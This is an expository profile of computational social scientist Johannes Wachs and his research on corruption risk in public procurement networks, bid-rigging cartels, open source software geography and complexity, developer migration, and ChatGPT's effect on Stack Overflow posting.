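# Johannes Wachs: career and research, from corruption networks to generative AI

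## Career and doctoral research on corruption in public contracts

Johannes Wachs is a computational social scientist who works in Budapest and Vienna. He studies corruption, software development and, since 2023, artificial intelligence, mostly by looking for structure in records that people and organisations created for other purposes.

Wachs works with digital trace data, which are by-products of activity, such as contract notices, code changes and forum posts, that researchers later reuse. Much of the analysis treats the data as a network, a set of actors (nodes) and the ties between them (edges). In his doctorate, the actors were governments and the firms they buy from. Since then he has mostly studied programmers, using data from GitHub and Stack Overflow. GitHub is the largest online platform where programmers store code and work on it together. Each recorded change to a project's code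 is called a commit. Much of the code there is open source, which means anyone may read, use and change it. Stack Overflow is the largest public question-and-answer site for programmers. His newest subject is generative AI, which produces text or code on request. The main kind is the large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT.

### Career

Johannes Wachs earned bachelor's degrees in mathematics and economics from Tulane University in New Orleans in 2009 and a master's in applied mathematics from Central European University (CEU) in Budapest in 2012, according to a 2024 speaker biography from OpenForum Europe. He returned to CEU in 2015 for a doctorate in network science, which he finished in 2019 under the physicist János Kertész. As a student he held visiting posts in Oxford, in Budapest and at the Hertie School of Governance, according to the Complexity Science Hub, a research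 institute in Vienna whose faculty he joined in April 2020. His CV from Corvinus University of Budapest shows that after his doctorate he was a postdoctoral fellow at RWTH Aachen University in Germany from 2019 to 2020, then an assistant professor at the Vienna University of Economics and Business from 2020 to 2023.

By 2024 he was at Corvinus, but sources differ on his title. The 2024 biography lists him as an associate professor in the Institute of Data Analytics and Information Science, while the university's pages from 2026 list him as a senior research fellow at the Corvinus Institute for Advanced Studies. "Associate professor" is probably the older title, though the Complexity Science Hub still uses it on an undated page. He is also a research fellow at the Centre for Economic and Regional Studies in Budapest, which EconPapers' *Details about Johannes Wachs* still listed in April 2026.

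In February 2026 Wachs became director of the Center for Collective Learning at Corvinus University of Budapest, a group that studies how knowledge grows, moves and decays. César Hidalgo, an economic complexity researcher at the Toulouse School of Economics, founded it in 2023 and still holds the European research chair that supports it. The grant called for a permanent director in Budapest by the end of its third year, according to the university's *New Director of the Center for Collective Learning (CCL) at Corvinus* (2026). Wachs also runs the university's master's programme in social data science.

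In July 2026, Wachs received a grant and a fellowship, according to Corvinus University of Budapest. The Hungarian Academy of Sciences gave him 290 million forints for a new research group on innovation (*Corvinus researcher Johannes Wachs wins the 2026 MTA Lendület grant*, 2026). The Microsoft AI Economy Institute chose him as one of 23 fellows from more than 800 applicants (*Corvinus researcher joins Microsoft's global AI research team*, 2026).

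### Four million contracts

Corruption is hard to measure because the people involved hide it. Convictions are a poor sample, since the courts may also be corrupt where corruption is worst, and surveys mostly record what people believe. In his dissertation, *Network Approaches to the Study of Corruption*, Wachs (2019) argued that corruption always happens between actors, such as a minister and a son-in-law who owns a construction company. Large schemes need many such ties, so they should leave traces in records of who does business with whom. Wachs looked for these traces in public procurement, in which governments buy goods, services and building work from private firms. Procurement makes up as much as a fifth of GDP in rich countries, and governments increasingly publish the contracts online.

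Wachs worked with Kertész and Mihály Fazekas, a corruption researcher at CEU, to compare whole countries. *Corruption Risk in Contracting Markets* (Wachs, Fazekas and Kertész, 2019) covers 4,098,771 contracts from the EU's official procurement journal, across 26 countries from 2008 to 2016. (The paper describes all 26 as EU members, but its summary table includes Norway and omits Malta.) EU law requires publication there only for contracts above 5.2 million euros for building works and above 135,000 euros for goods and services. The same firm often appears under several spellings, so the team first trained software to merge the duplicates, each of which would otherwise have looked like another small firm with few contracts. In France this cut the number of suppliers from 364,125 to 200,584.

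Their signal of corruption risk is single bidding, where a competition for a public contract attracts only one bid. The reasoning, which comes from fieldwork, is that an official who wants a friendly firm to win has to keep the others out, perhaps with a very short deadline or a specification that only one firm can meet, and this often results in a single bid. Single-bid rates ran from under 10 per cent in some countries to over 30 per cent in others.

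Across countries, single-bidding rates correlated at .65 to .72 with five established indices of corruption or quality of government, where 1 would be a perfect match. The two kinds of measure therefore share roughly two fifths to half of their variation. This is decent evidence that single bidding reflects corruption at the country level, but little evidence that it identifies corrupt contracts within a country. The indices also rely heavily on the same perceptions whose biases gave the team a reason to look for a better measure.

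### How the method works

The network has two sides, public buyers and winning firms. An edge joins a buyer to each firm that has won a contract from it, and the weight of the edge is the number of contracts. Take an invented market with four buyers, four firms and 20 contracts:

| Buyer | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C | Firm D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City hall | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Hospital | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
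| School | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Village | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 20 |

The core of this market can be found by removing the least active participants step by step and recounting the contracts after each removal. The village and Firm D are removed first because they have only three contracts each. This leaves the school with two contracts and Firm C with three, so they are removed next. The city hall, the hospital, Firm A and Firm B remain, each with six contracts inside the group. Wachs and colleagues count a participant as core if the level at which it drops out is higher than the average number of contracts on its side of the market. Here that average is five for both buyers and firms, so all four remaining participants qualify. The contracts between them make up 12 of the 20, giving the market a centralisation of 60 per cent, at the top of the range of 20 to 60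 per cent that the team found in most real markets.

Suppose that five of the contracts drew a single bid, and that four of those five are in the core. The core's single-bid rate is then 4 in 12, or 33 per cent, against 25 per cent for the whole market. One way to test whether the core is riskier is to keep the network fixed, reassign the five single-bid labels at random, and repeat many times. On average three labels land in the core, but four or more land there about 31 per cent of the time, so in a market this small the excess is not evidence of higher risk. With thousands of contracts, a gap of the same proportions would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

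In the real comparison, each of the team's 1,000 shuffles also moves labels only between contracts in the same broad product class, because some goods attract few bidders anywhere. If the hospital's six contracts were the only ones for medicines and included all four of the core's single bids, those four labels could never leave the hospital. The expected number of single bids in the core would then rise from 3 to about 4.4, so the actual four would be slightly fewer than expected instead of more.

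### Where the risk sits

Corruption risk is clustered in every country in the data. The team used an algorithm to sort buyer–firm relationships into communities that share partners, then measured how much the single-bid rate varied between communities. It varied at least twice as much as in the shuffled versions, and in some countries more than eight times as much. An investigator who has caught one corrupt buyer or firm should therefore look at its neighbours next, which should be most useful where clustering is strongest.

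Countries with more centralised markets, where core participants account for a larger share of contracts, also tend to have higher single-bid rates overall and worse scores on a survey-based index of government quality. In the shuffled comparison, however, single bids are not consistently concentrated in the core. The Czech Republic and Hungary have similar overall rates, but single bids are unusually common in the core of the Czech market and at the periphery of the Hungarian one. In Portugal and Italy, they tend to be concentrated in the core. In Poland and Latvia, risk clusters strongly but favours neither the core nor the periphery.

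So a country's overall rate of corruption risk does not seem to reveal where that risk is located. The location also matters for policy, since a central government is a poor choice to lead reform if the risk is concentrated there. The evidence for a link between centralisation and risk is weaker. It is a simple correlation across 26 countries, with no adjustment for size or wealth, and Wachs and colleagues concede that the mechanism is unclear.

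### Innocent single bids

A contract can attract a single bid for honest reasons, such as when only one firm makes a niche product or the government is buying in an emergency. Wachs and colleagues accept this and say that no individual case is evidence of corruption, but they give two reasons why the overall pattern should still be informative. The contracts in their data are large, so firms that could do the work are likely to notice them. The shuffling also compares contracts for similar goods, such as medicines with medicines and furniture with furniture.

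This deals with part of the problem, but the product classes are very broad. Medicines and medical equipment share a class, so a hospital that buys mostly patented drugs, each with a single maker, would still look suspicious next to one that buys bandages. The analysis also leaves out geography. If a remote region has only one builder big enough for the job, it will produce a cluster of single bids even if nobody has done anything wrong, and the team suggests adding location data in future work. Emergencies also cluster in time and place. The correction for product class applies only to comparisons within a country, while the finding about centralisation rests on raw national rates.

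Single bidding can also miss corruption, since a rigged tender with two sham bids counts as competitive. These errors make it more useful for deciding where to look than for counting corrupt deals.

### Towns and their friendships

In the Hungarian chapter of his dissertation, Wachs looked to the social life of towns to explain why some places carry more corruption risk than others under the same national laws. In *Social capital predicts corruption risk in towns*, Wachs, Yasseri and colleagues (2018) matched 20,524 contracts that 169 towns had awarded between 2006 and 2014 with the friendship network of iWiW, a Hungarian social networking site that about 40 per cent of adults once used. Wachs had the idea of joining the two datasets, according to the dissertation's statement of contributions.

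The team computed two scores for each town. Fragmentation is high where users split into tight groups with few friendships between them. Diversity is high where a typical user's friends come from unconnected circles, often in other towns. The team expected closed groups to favour their own members, and more diverse friendships to encourage people to treat strangers impartially.

The results were as expected. The risk score was the share of a town's contracts that drew a single bid or never went to open competition, and the regressions controlled for factors including income, education, unemployment and the mayor's usual winning margin. A town one standard deviation above average in fragmentation had a risk score about half a standard deviation higher than a town one standard deviation below average. The same difference in diversity was associated with a risk score a full standard deviation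 lower. Adding the network scores raised the share of variation the model explains from 16 to 23 per cent, so most of the difference between towns remains unexplained.

Unlike the European study, this one also includes a check against a known scandal. The EU's anti-fraud office had reported "serious irregularities" in 35 municipal street-lighting contracts that went to one company. In the towns involved, 64 per cent of contracts were single-bid or closed, compared with 58 per cent elsewhere. The difference is statistically significant but too small to identify the scandal towns. Wachs and colleagues make no causal claim, since corruption may itself wear down trust between groups. iWiW's users were also not a representative sample of Hungarians.

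### When the government changes

If political favour decides who wins contracts, a new government should bring new winners. Fazekas and Wachs (2020), in *Corruption and the Network Structure of Public Contracting Markets across Government Change*, tested this with Hungarian contracts from 2009 to 2014 and Czech ones from 2006 to 2013. They measured corruption risk with an index that averages several red flags, including unpublished calls, short deadlines and lone bids, rather than with single bidding alone. They also dropped markets with fewer than three suppliers, which answers the niche-goods objection more firmly than the earlier study did.

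Buyers with one more red flag on average dealt with 10 to 15 per cent fewer suppliers. Fazekas and Wachs interpreted this as exclusion. They labelled a buyer "captured" if its risk index was above average and its suppliers overlapped less than average with those of similar buyers. They also correlated each buyer's distribution of spending among firms in one year with its distribution two years later. Across the 2010 change of government, this correlation was 38 per cent lower for captured buyers than for others in Hungary, and 21 per cent lower in the Czech Republic.

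That is what one would expect if favoured firms lose their patrons. But the evidence comes from only one change of government in each country, and captured Hungarian buyers also changed suppliers more than others between 2012 and 2014, when the same party stayed in power. The regressions found no effect within the election year. Fazekas and Wachs suggest that a new elite needs some time to capture an institution, which would explain both results, but this is hard to check with so few elections.

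### Cartels

A cartel is a group of firms that secretly agree not to compete, and it can cheat the public without any official's help. Cartels are fragile because each member can gain in the short run by breaking the agreement. In *A network approach to cartel detection in public auction markets*, Wachs and Kertész (2019) reasoned that these agreements should last longest among firms that often bid against each other and rarely against anyone else, and that bidding data would reveal those firms.

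In their network, the nodes are firms, and the weight of the edge between two firms is the number of contracts both bid on divided by the number that either bid on. If two firms each bid on ten contracts, six of them the same, the weight is 6/14, or 0.43. An algorithm then grows small groups around each firm, and each group gets two scores. Coherence is the geometric mean of the edge weights inside the group divided by their arithmetic mean, which equals 1 when all the weights are equal. Exclusivity is the share of the members' total edge weight that stays inside the group.

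Wachs and Kertész first tested their algorithm on the market for school milk in 1980s Ohio, where two dairies had confessed to rigging bids with a third. It grouped the three firms together in every year of the data, with high scores on both measures. They then applied it to nearly 150,000 contracts from the Republic of Georgia between 2011 and 2016, flagging a group as suspicious if both its scores were higher than those of 80 per cent of groups in a shuffled market. When only group members bid, suspicious groups won at 93.8 per cent of the maximum price on average, against 91.4 per cent for other groups. Their prices also varied less, and their bids were closer together. Members legally protested one another's wins in 13 per cent of suspicious groups and 24 per cent of the others.

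All of these are familiar signs of collusion, but Georgia had no confirmed procurement cartels, so nobody knows how many of the flagged groups were cartels. Wachs and Kertész describe their two scores as closer to necessary conditions than to sufficient ones. They also simulated 5,000 markets and found that coherent and exclusive groups colluded far more often. This result is less independent support than it seems, because they programmed the firms to collude only with partners they met repeatedly.

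*Public procurement cartels* (2026), by Fazekas, Tóth and colleagues, was a much harder test, with many proven cartels instead of one. The team gathered court records on 73 cartels from seven European countries between 2004 and 2021. The paper lists Wachs's contributions as supervision, validation, editing and help with the funding. The team compared 6,548 contracts that members won while their cartel was running with 9,068 that the same firms won after it ended. They trained several algorithms to tell the two kinds apart using cartel screens, which are statistical warning signs such as unusual prices, numbers of bids or subcontracting.

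The best model, a random forest (many decision trees that vote on each contract), classified 84 per cent of contracts correctly when its training data included other contracts from the same cartels. Accuracy fell to about 72 per cent on cartels absent from the training data, and to 69 per cent on a country absent from it. A rule that labelled every contract clean would be right 58 per cent of the time in the pooled data. False alarms rose more steeply than accuracy fell, from 12 per cent of clean contracts to 43 per cent when the cartels were new to the model, as they would be for an authority searching for unknown cartels.

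Predicted risk was high for firms whose contracts drew very few bids and higher still for those whose contracts drew very many. This fits two known cartel tactics, holding bids back and flooding a tender with losing ones. A single bid can therefore point to a corrupt official, a cartel or neither, as Fazekas and colleagues themselves warn.

They then scored about 3.3 million contracts in the seven countries and rated roughly a third of them as high risk. Because false alarms are common on unfamiliar cartels and the training data contain no firms from outside proven cartels, the figure is more useful for deciding which markets an authority might check first than for estimating how much collusion there is.

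## Where open source software is made and by whom

After his doctorate, Wachs turned from public contracts to open source software. The records are similar, since each commit shows who contributed to which project and when. It is less obvious why a city or country should care, economically, whether the people who write the code live there, because programmers can work together from anywhere and anyone can download the result for free.

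Some of the benefits of open source software stay local. In *The Geography of Open Source Software* (2021), Wachs, Schueller and colleagues reviewed evidence that firms learn by contributing to open source projects, that a public record of good code helps programmers find partners and investors, and that places with more open source activity have more technology start-ups. Programmers also learn from others who work nearby, much as engineers in older industries do.

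Official statistics show little of this activity. Juhász, Wachs and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Software Complexity of Nations* that code crosses borders through downloads and cloud services, not through customs. Trade statistics lump different kinds of work together as "computer and information services", and employment statistics do not record which programming languages people use. Patents cover only inventions that someone can protect, and free software often involves no sale.

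### Half a million programmers

Wachs and colleagues studied the 1,124,874 GitHub accounts with at least 100 public commits over 2019 and 2020, or about one a week. In early 2021 they looked up the free-text location on each user's profile and used a mapping service to match different names for the same place, such as "Wien" and "Vienna". If that failed, they tried a linked Twitter account and then the user's email address, where an ending such as .jp suggests Japan. They assigned 587,852 developers (52 per cent) to a country, and 415,783 of those to a region or city.

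The United States had 24.6 per cent of the located developers, down from 38.7 per cent in a 2010 study of GitHub. Russia's share rose from 2.3 to 4.3 per cent and Brazil's from 3.6 to 4.4 per cent. China and India, now at 5.8 and 5.4 per cent, were not among the top ten countries in 2010, so their shares must have more than doubled. The San Francisco Bay Area's share of the world's developers fell from over 7 to about 3.7 per cent. The comparison is rough because another team produced the 2010 figures with its own methods, but the shift towards Asia, Latin America and Eastern Europe is large.

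Within countries, developers still cluster. To measure this, Wachs and colleagues took the absolute difference between each region's share of a country's developers and its share of the population, added up the differences, and divided by the largest total possible. The score is 0 if developers are spread across regions in the same proportions as the population and 1 if they all live in the least populated region. Suppose a country has two regions, with 80 and 20 per cent of the population, and each has half of the developers. Each difference is 30 percentage points, so the total is 60 out of a possible 160 and the score is 0.375.

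The average score in European countries was 0.41 for open source developers, compared with 0.23 for high-tech workers and 0.09 for people with higher education. Part of the gap may arise because people who live in suburbs may give the nearest big city as their location. The team merged London's five regions for this reason, but the same habit could inflate the scores of other countries where a capital and its suburbs count as separate regions.

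### Local policy

Wachs and colleagues then asked which kinds of places have many developers per head. Across countries, income, internet access and population explain about 63 per cent of the variation, and broader measures of human development and economic sophistication raise this to 80 per cent. Within the EU, similar indicators do worse. They explain 39 per cent of the variation between regions, and 54 per cent in the best model, which adds the share of adults with higher education. (The paper's abstract rounds this down to "at most half".)

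The team argues from these results that governments should promote open source locally rather than nationally. Cities could support meetups and pair experienced developers with beginners, universities could have students contribute to real projects, and regional science funders could require the researchers they pay to release their code. Most existing policy instead encourages public bodies to use open source software because it is cheaper.

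The clustering is a good reason to look below the national level, but it does not show that local programmes create more developers, and the team did not evaluate any. They suggest that the unexplained half of the regional variation leaves room for policy to matter, but that half also includes measurement error and everything else missing from the model. The clearest success in their review is a national law. In 2012 France told public bodies to consider open source when buying software, and Frank Nagle estimated that this raised the number of new IT start-ups by 9 to 18 per cent a year.

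The map also depends on what people disclose. It undercounts developers in countries where programmers leave the location field blank, and the other sources fill the gaps unevenly. Email address endings account for 30 per cent of the Swiss developers in the data but less than 10 per cent of the American ones. Switzerland has 1.9 times as many developers per head as the United States in the full data, but only 1.5 times as many in GitHub profiles alone.

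GitHub is an imperfect sample too. The data leave out rival platforms such as GitLab and private code, so a region whose programmers mostly work for banks could barely appear in them. Class projects and personal web pages count as much as widely used software. The results hold when the team requires 200 commits instead of 100, but this check doesn't account for programmers who never publish their code.

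### Software complexity

Juhász and colleagues, including César Hidalgo, used the economic complexity index to estimate what a country's developers can do, not just how many there are. Hidalgo and Ricardo Hausmann introduced the index in 2009 to infer a country's capabilities from its exports. The team used GitHub's own counts of developers by country and programming language, covering 163 countries and 150 languages from 2020 to 2023. GitHub assigns developers to countries by the internet address from which they upload code, which avoids relying on blank or outdated profiles. The team grouped languages often used in the same project into 59 bundles, such as HTML, CSS and JavaScript for websites.

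The first step is to find each country's specialities, using a ratio called revealed comparative advantage:

$$R_{ck} = \frac{X_{ck}/X_c}{X_k/X}$$

Here $X_{ck}$ is the number of developers in country $c$ who use bundle $k$, $X_c$ is the country's total over all bundles, $X_k$ is the bundle's total over all countries, and $X$ is the grand total. A country specialises in a bundle if the ratio is at least 1, meaning that the bundle's share of activity there is at least as large as its share worldwide. Take an invented world with three countries and three bundles:

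| Country | Websites | Data science | Systems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 10 | 100 |
| C | 80 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| World | 150 | 90 | 60 | 300 |

Data science makes up 40 per cent of activity in country A and 30 per cent worldwide, so the ratio is 0.40/0.30, or 1.33. Country A also specialises in systems programming, with a ratio of 2. Country B specialises in data science (1.33) and, barely, in websites (exactly 1). Country C specialises only in websites (1.6).

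The second step is to score countries and bundles together. A country's complexity is the average complexity of the bundles it specialises in, and a bundle's complexity is the average complexity of the countries that specialise in it. Because each score depends on the other, one can start with arbitrary scores and average back and forth. The scores converge on a single value, and the index is the pattern of differences that fades last, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the example, A scores 1.3, B scores −0.2 and C scores −1.1. A and B both have two specialities, but A ranks higher because no other country specialises in systems programming, while B shares websites with C.

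### What the index predicts

The software index often agrees with indices built from exports, patents and research papers, but sometimes differs greatly from them. On a scale from −1 to 1, Russia scores 0.11 for exports, which are mostly natural resources, and 0.87 for software.

Across 93 countries, the export index, population and natural resources together explain 69 per cent of the variation in GDP per head. Adding the software index raises this to 75 per cent. Countries with more complex software also tend to have less income inequality, though Juhász and colleagues had inequality data for only 48 countries. These countries also tend to have lower emissions relative to GDP, but this link is no longer statistically significant once the models include all four indices.

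The correlation does not show that complex software makes a country richer. Rich countries can afford the universities and technology firms that produce a wide range of programmers, which would produce the same pattern. The team describes its models as controlled correlation tests. It got similar estimates with an instrumental variable, a technique meant to rule out reverse causation, but this works only if the instrument is connected to income only through software complexity.

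Growth would be a more direct test, since a country's capabilities should lead to growth over time. Neither the software index nor the export index significantly predicted growth between 2020 and 2023. Juhász and colleagues expected this because the period was short and included the recovery from the pandemic. Their conclusion still lists growth among the outcomes that the software index helps predict, although their test does not support this.

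The team also found that countries tend to move into software close to what they already make. Two bundles count as close if the same countries tend to specialise in both. When a bundle was one standard deviation closer than average to a country's existing specialities, the country had about a 12 to 13 per cent chance of taking it up, instead of 5 to 6 per cent. The data contain only 42 such moves, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

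### How programmers learn

Individual programmers also tend to take up skills related to those they already have. In *Using digital traces to analyze software work*, Feng, Wachs and colleagues (2025) studied Stack Overflow from 2008 to June 2023, a period in which users posted about 23 million questions. Each question has tags naming tools or concepts, and the team grouped tags that often appear together into 237 skills, such as developing AI models. They treated users as having a skill if they answered questions about it, and two skills as related if the same people had both more often than expected by chance. In a given year, users had a 14.3 per cent chance of starting to answer questions about a new skill if it was among those most closely related to their existing skills, and a 0.9 per cent chance if it was among the least related.

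The team used about 46,000 job advertisements to test whether its map of skills from Stack Overflow also applied to jobs. It hid some of the skills listed in each advertisement and tried to predict them from the others. Skills closely related to the visible ones were among those hidden 19.6 per cent of the time, compared with 1.0 per cent for unrelated skills. Among the 3,949 advertisements that gave a salary, jobs whose skills had a 10 per cent higher estimated value paid about 9 per cent more. These results are good evidence that the skills matter outside Stack Overflow.

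Surprisingly, programmers generally moved into skills with lower estimated salaries, perhaps because those are easier to learn, but people answering questions about the programming language Python moved into better-paid ones. Feng and colleagues suggest that Python makes valuable skills easier to acquire, which would help explain its popularity. But people already heading for well-paid fields such as machine learning may choose Python because those fields use it. A first answer is also a late sign of learning, since someone may have had the skill for years before posting.

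### Projects that depend on a few people

Open source projects build on each other's code, so a problem in one can spread to many. In 2016 a programmer withdrew an 11-line JavaScript library (a reusable package of code), and services across the web broke. Wachs has studied this kind of risk in Rust, a programming language released in 2015. For *Evolving collaboration, dependencies, and use in the Rust Open Source Software ecosystem*, Schueller, Wachs and colleagues (2022) assembled eight years of records on more than 72,000 developers and 74,000 libraries.

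Schueller and Wachs (2022) used these records in *Modeling Interconnected Social and Technical Risks in Open Source Software Ecosystems* to simulate the effect of each developer leaving. In their model, a library's chance of failure is $1 - \sqrt{c \times d}$, where $c$ is the share of its past contributions made by developers who remain and $d$ is the share of the libraries it relies on that still work. If $c$ is one half and $d$ is two thirds, the chance of failure is about 42 per cent. The failure then spreads to libraries that depend on the failed one, and the model weights the damage by downloads. Ten developers accounted for 43 per cent of the total risk.

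Schueller and Wachs also simulated adding one developer to each of ten libraries. This cut the total risk by 14.8 per cent when they chose the libraries with their own risk ranking, 6.5 per cent when they chose the most downloaded, and 0.1 per cent when they chose those with the most GitHub stars (similar to likes). The comparison favours their ranking, because they used the same model to produce it and to measure the results. When they added 100 developers, choosing by downloads cut the risk almost as much as using their ranking (43.7 against 45.3 per cent), so a funder with enough money could simply support the most downloaded libraries.

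The simulation assumes that nobody replaces a developer who leaves. Betti, Gallo and colleagues (2024) studied such replacements in *The dynamics of leadership and success in software development teams*. In 6,165 Rust projects, the most active developer typically made more than half of the commits. In 618 projects, or 10 per cent, someone else took over as lead developer. The team matched 135 of these with similar projects that kept their lead. A year after the change, star counts had grown by 23 percentage points more in the projects with a new lead (95 per cent confidence interval: 6 to 40). The results for JavaScript and Python were similar.

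Betti and colleagues leave the direction of cause open. A project that is becoming popular may attract the person who later takes over, so their finding does not mean that projects should replace their leaders. It is also consistent with the simulation, because these projects already had a successor at work. A year before the change, the old and new leads were each making about 30 per cent of new commits.

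### Leaving and returning

Losing programmers can also be a problem for a whole country. In his sole-authored study *Digital Traces of Brain Drain*, Wachs (2022) rechecked the locations of 15,543 active developers whose GitHub profiles had placed them in Russia in February 2021, a year before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. By November 2022, 11.1 per cent listed a new country, compared with 2.8 per cent of developers from ten other countries in the region. Those who left had been more active than those who stayed, averaging 418 commits over 2019 and 2020 against 301, and accounted for about a fifth of Russian developers' collaborations abroad.

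Self-reported locations are especially doubtful here. A freelancer in Moscow might claim to live elsewhere to keep foreign clients. Another 13.2 per cent of the Russian developers had removed or obscured their location, against 2.4 per cent in the comparison countries. Some of the moves may have happened before the invasion. Wachs estimates that between 11 and 30 per cent of active developers left Russia and Belarus. The top of that range is probably too high, because it counts everyone who deleted their profile or hid their location as having left, and about 5 per cent of developers in the comparison countries did the same.

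In *Catch-Up and Come Home*, Varga, Kollányi and Wachs (2026) studied whether developers who emigrate return. They used ten snapshots of GitHub profiles between 2012 and 2026 to find 277,502 developers who had appeared in more than one country. Of those they could follow for five years, 8.8 per cent had returned to the country where they first appeared. The rate was 16 per cent for Spain and under 5 per cent for India.

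To test whether economic growth at home draws people back, the team compared developers who took the same route, such as from India to the United States, in different years. Those whose home economy had grown more relative to their new country's since they left were more likely to return. The result depends on comparing people on the same route. The relationship is negative in the raw data because some fast-growing countries with much lower incomes, such as India, have low return rates for other reasons.

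When Varga and colleagues kept only developers who had edited another part of their profile after moving, the estimated effect was 42 per cent larger, so outdated profiles do not seem to explain the finding. They do make the 8.8 per cent figure too low, as do emigrants who had left home before their first snapshot. The team cites a study of employment records, which found that 38 per cent of skilled migrants return within ten years.

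Using growth forecasts from the International Monetary Fund, the team predicts that India's return rate will rise by about 12 per cent between 2026 and 2035, from 1.2 to about 1.3 per cent a year. Of the roughly 33,000 Indian developers abroad in the data, about 46 more would go home each year.

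## How ChatGPT changed posting on Stack Overflow

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By then Wachs had spent several years studying how programmers work together, mainly through their activity on GitHub. ChatGPT could answer many programming questions, so programmers could ask it privately instead of posting publicly on Stack Overflow. On 14 July 2023, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs released *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, which estimated how much posting on the site had fallen. PNAS Nexus published the final version in September 2024 as *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*. Maria del Rio-Chanona, the first author, works at University College London and is a member of the Complexity Science Hub. Nadzeya Laurentsyeva is an economist at LMU Munich.

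A digital public good is an online resource that anyone can use without leaving less for others. Stack Overflow is a good example, since one answer can help thousands of people who never asked the question. Language models also learn from it. The team worried that ChatGPT would draw people away from the kind of site that had supplied its training data.

### The comparison

Posting was already in decline. Weekly questions and answers fell from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, or roughly 7,000 fewer each year. In the six months after ChatGPT's release they fell to about 40,000, which is nearly three years' worth of the earlier decline. (The team puts it at more than five years' worth, which does not fit these figures.)

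To separate ChatGPT's effect from other changes, the team used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a less affected one. Suppose weekly posts fall from 60,000 to 45,000 on Stack Overflow and from 1,000 to 900 on a comparison site. If Stack Overflow had also lost 10 per cent, it would have 54,000 posts. Its 45,000 posts are 17 per cent fewer, a gap the team would attribute to ChatGPT.

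The team chose four comparison sites. Mathematics Stack Exchange and MathOverflow cover university and research mathematics, and the free version of ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics, scoring in the bottom fifth on advanced high-school exams. The Russian-language Stack Overflow and China's Segmentfault cover programming, but OpenAI did not officially offer ChatGPT in either country. The main analysis runs from January 2022 to May 2023 and uses this regression:

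$$\log(\text{Posts}_{p,t}) = \alpha_p + \lambda_t + \beta \times \text{Treated}_{p,t} + \epsilon_{p,t}$$

The left side is the logarithm of the number of posts on site $p$ in week $t$. The site fixed effect $\alpha_p$ removes stable differences between sites, such as Stack Overflow's much greater size, and the week fixed effect $\lambda_t$ removes shocks that hit all five sites in the same week, such as Christmas. "Treated" equals 1 for Stack Overflow from the week of ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise, and $\epsilon_{p,t}$ is the variation the model doesn't explain. The coefficient $\beta$ is therefore the extra change on Stack Overflow after the release, relative to the other sites.

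The estimate of $\beta$ was −0.163. Because the model uses logarithms, this is a fall in posting of $1 - e^{-0.163}$, or 15 per cent. The standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 24 per cent. The estimated fall for questions alone was 10 per cent and was not statistically significant at the usual threshold, so answers must have fallen by more than questions.

The 15 per cent is an average over six months in which people were still taking up ChatGPT. The team's weekly estimates of the effect began to grow steadily after about eight weeks and levelled off at around 25 per cent by the end of April 2023. The 2023 version gave an average of 16 per cent, and its weekly estimates also ended at about 25 per cent. It used data going back to January 2019, a slightly different transformation of the post counts and a separate trend for each site.

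### Who stopped posting

The team repeated the analysis for users with different amounts of experience, leaving out Segmentfault because it lacked the necessary data. Posts by first-time posters fell by 8 per cent relative to the comparison sites. The fall was 22 per cent both for users with 1 to 10 earlier posts and for those with 11 to 100, and 15 per cent for those with more than 100. The more experienced users cut back on answers more than on questions. The team suggests that answering brings less recognition when fewer people use the site.

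Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues concluded from voting patterns and the results by experience that ChatGPT was displacing good posts as well as poor ones. They compared upvotes and downvotes five weeks after each post and found almost no change, whereas votes should have improved if ChatGPT had mainly replaced bad questions. The share of questions with a positive score rose slightly for a while, but the share with a negative score stayed flat.

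Posting fell most for widely used programming languages. Across 69 languages and related tools, those with more projects on GitHub tended to have larger falls (a correlation of −0.45), with Python and JavaScript among the worst affected. ChatGPT's training data included more examples of these languages, so it was probably a better substitute for human help. There was no clear link between the size of the fall and how well a language's programmers were paid.

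The team also used Stack Overflow's 2023 survey of 89,184 developers. ChatGPT users were 0.8 percentage points less likely to contribute every week than otherwise similar developers who did not use it. The difference is small, but the site recruited respondents mostly through its own channels and would have missed many people who had already left.

### How strong is the evidence?

Stack Overflow is the only site the analysis counts as affected by ChatGPT, so anything else that reduced posting there in late 2022 would look like an effect of ChatGPT. A slump in Western software jobs, for instance, might reduce programming questions in English without affecting Chinese programmers or mathematicians. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) provide the best evidence against such an explanation in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*. They found no fall in posting on Reddit's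 developer forums, although these covered many of the same topics as Stack Overflow, and they attribute this to stronger social ties on Reddit. Some of these forums may also have gained posts about AI, which would hide a loss of ordinary questions.

The earlier downward trend is less of a problem. Posting on Stack Overflow and the comparison sites followed similar trends before ChatGPT's release, and the results held when the team allowed each site its own trend or used only data from 2019 onward.

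People in Russia and China could reach ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide a user's location. If many did, the comparison sites lost posts too, and the estimated effect on Stack Overflow is too small. The team therefore calls its 25 per cent estimate a lower bound, but that is right only if nothing else was reducing posts on Stack Overflow at the same time. The results also held without the Russian and Chinese sites.

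Votes are the weakest part of the design. They show whether readers found a post useful, so a simple question that many people share can score highly. The team acknowledges that users may have been posting harder questions without any change in votes.

### Easy questions went first

Later research suggests that this is what happened. *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* reports that the number of questions fell by 14 per cent on average, and that the fall had reached 28 per cent by May 2023. The second figure is close to the PNAS Nexus result for all posts. The paper also reports that the quality of the remaining questions rose substantially, partly because simpler and weaker ones were more likely to disappear. Burtch and colleagues found that questions became more complex, though they measured this only by the share of long words.

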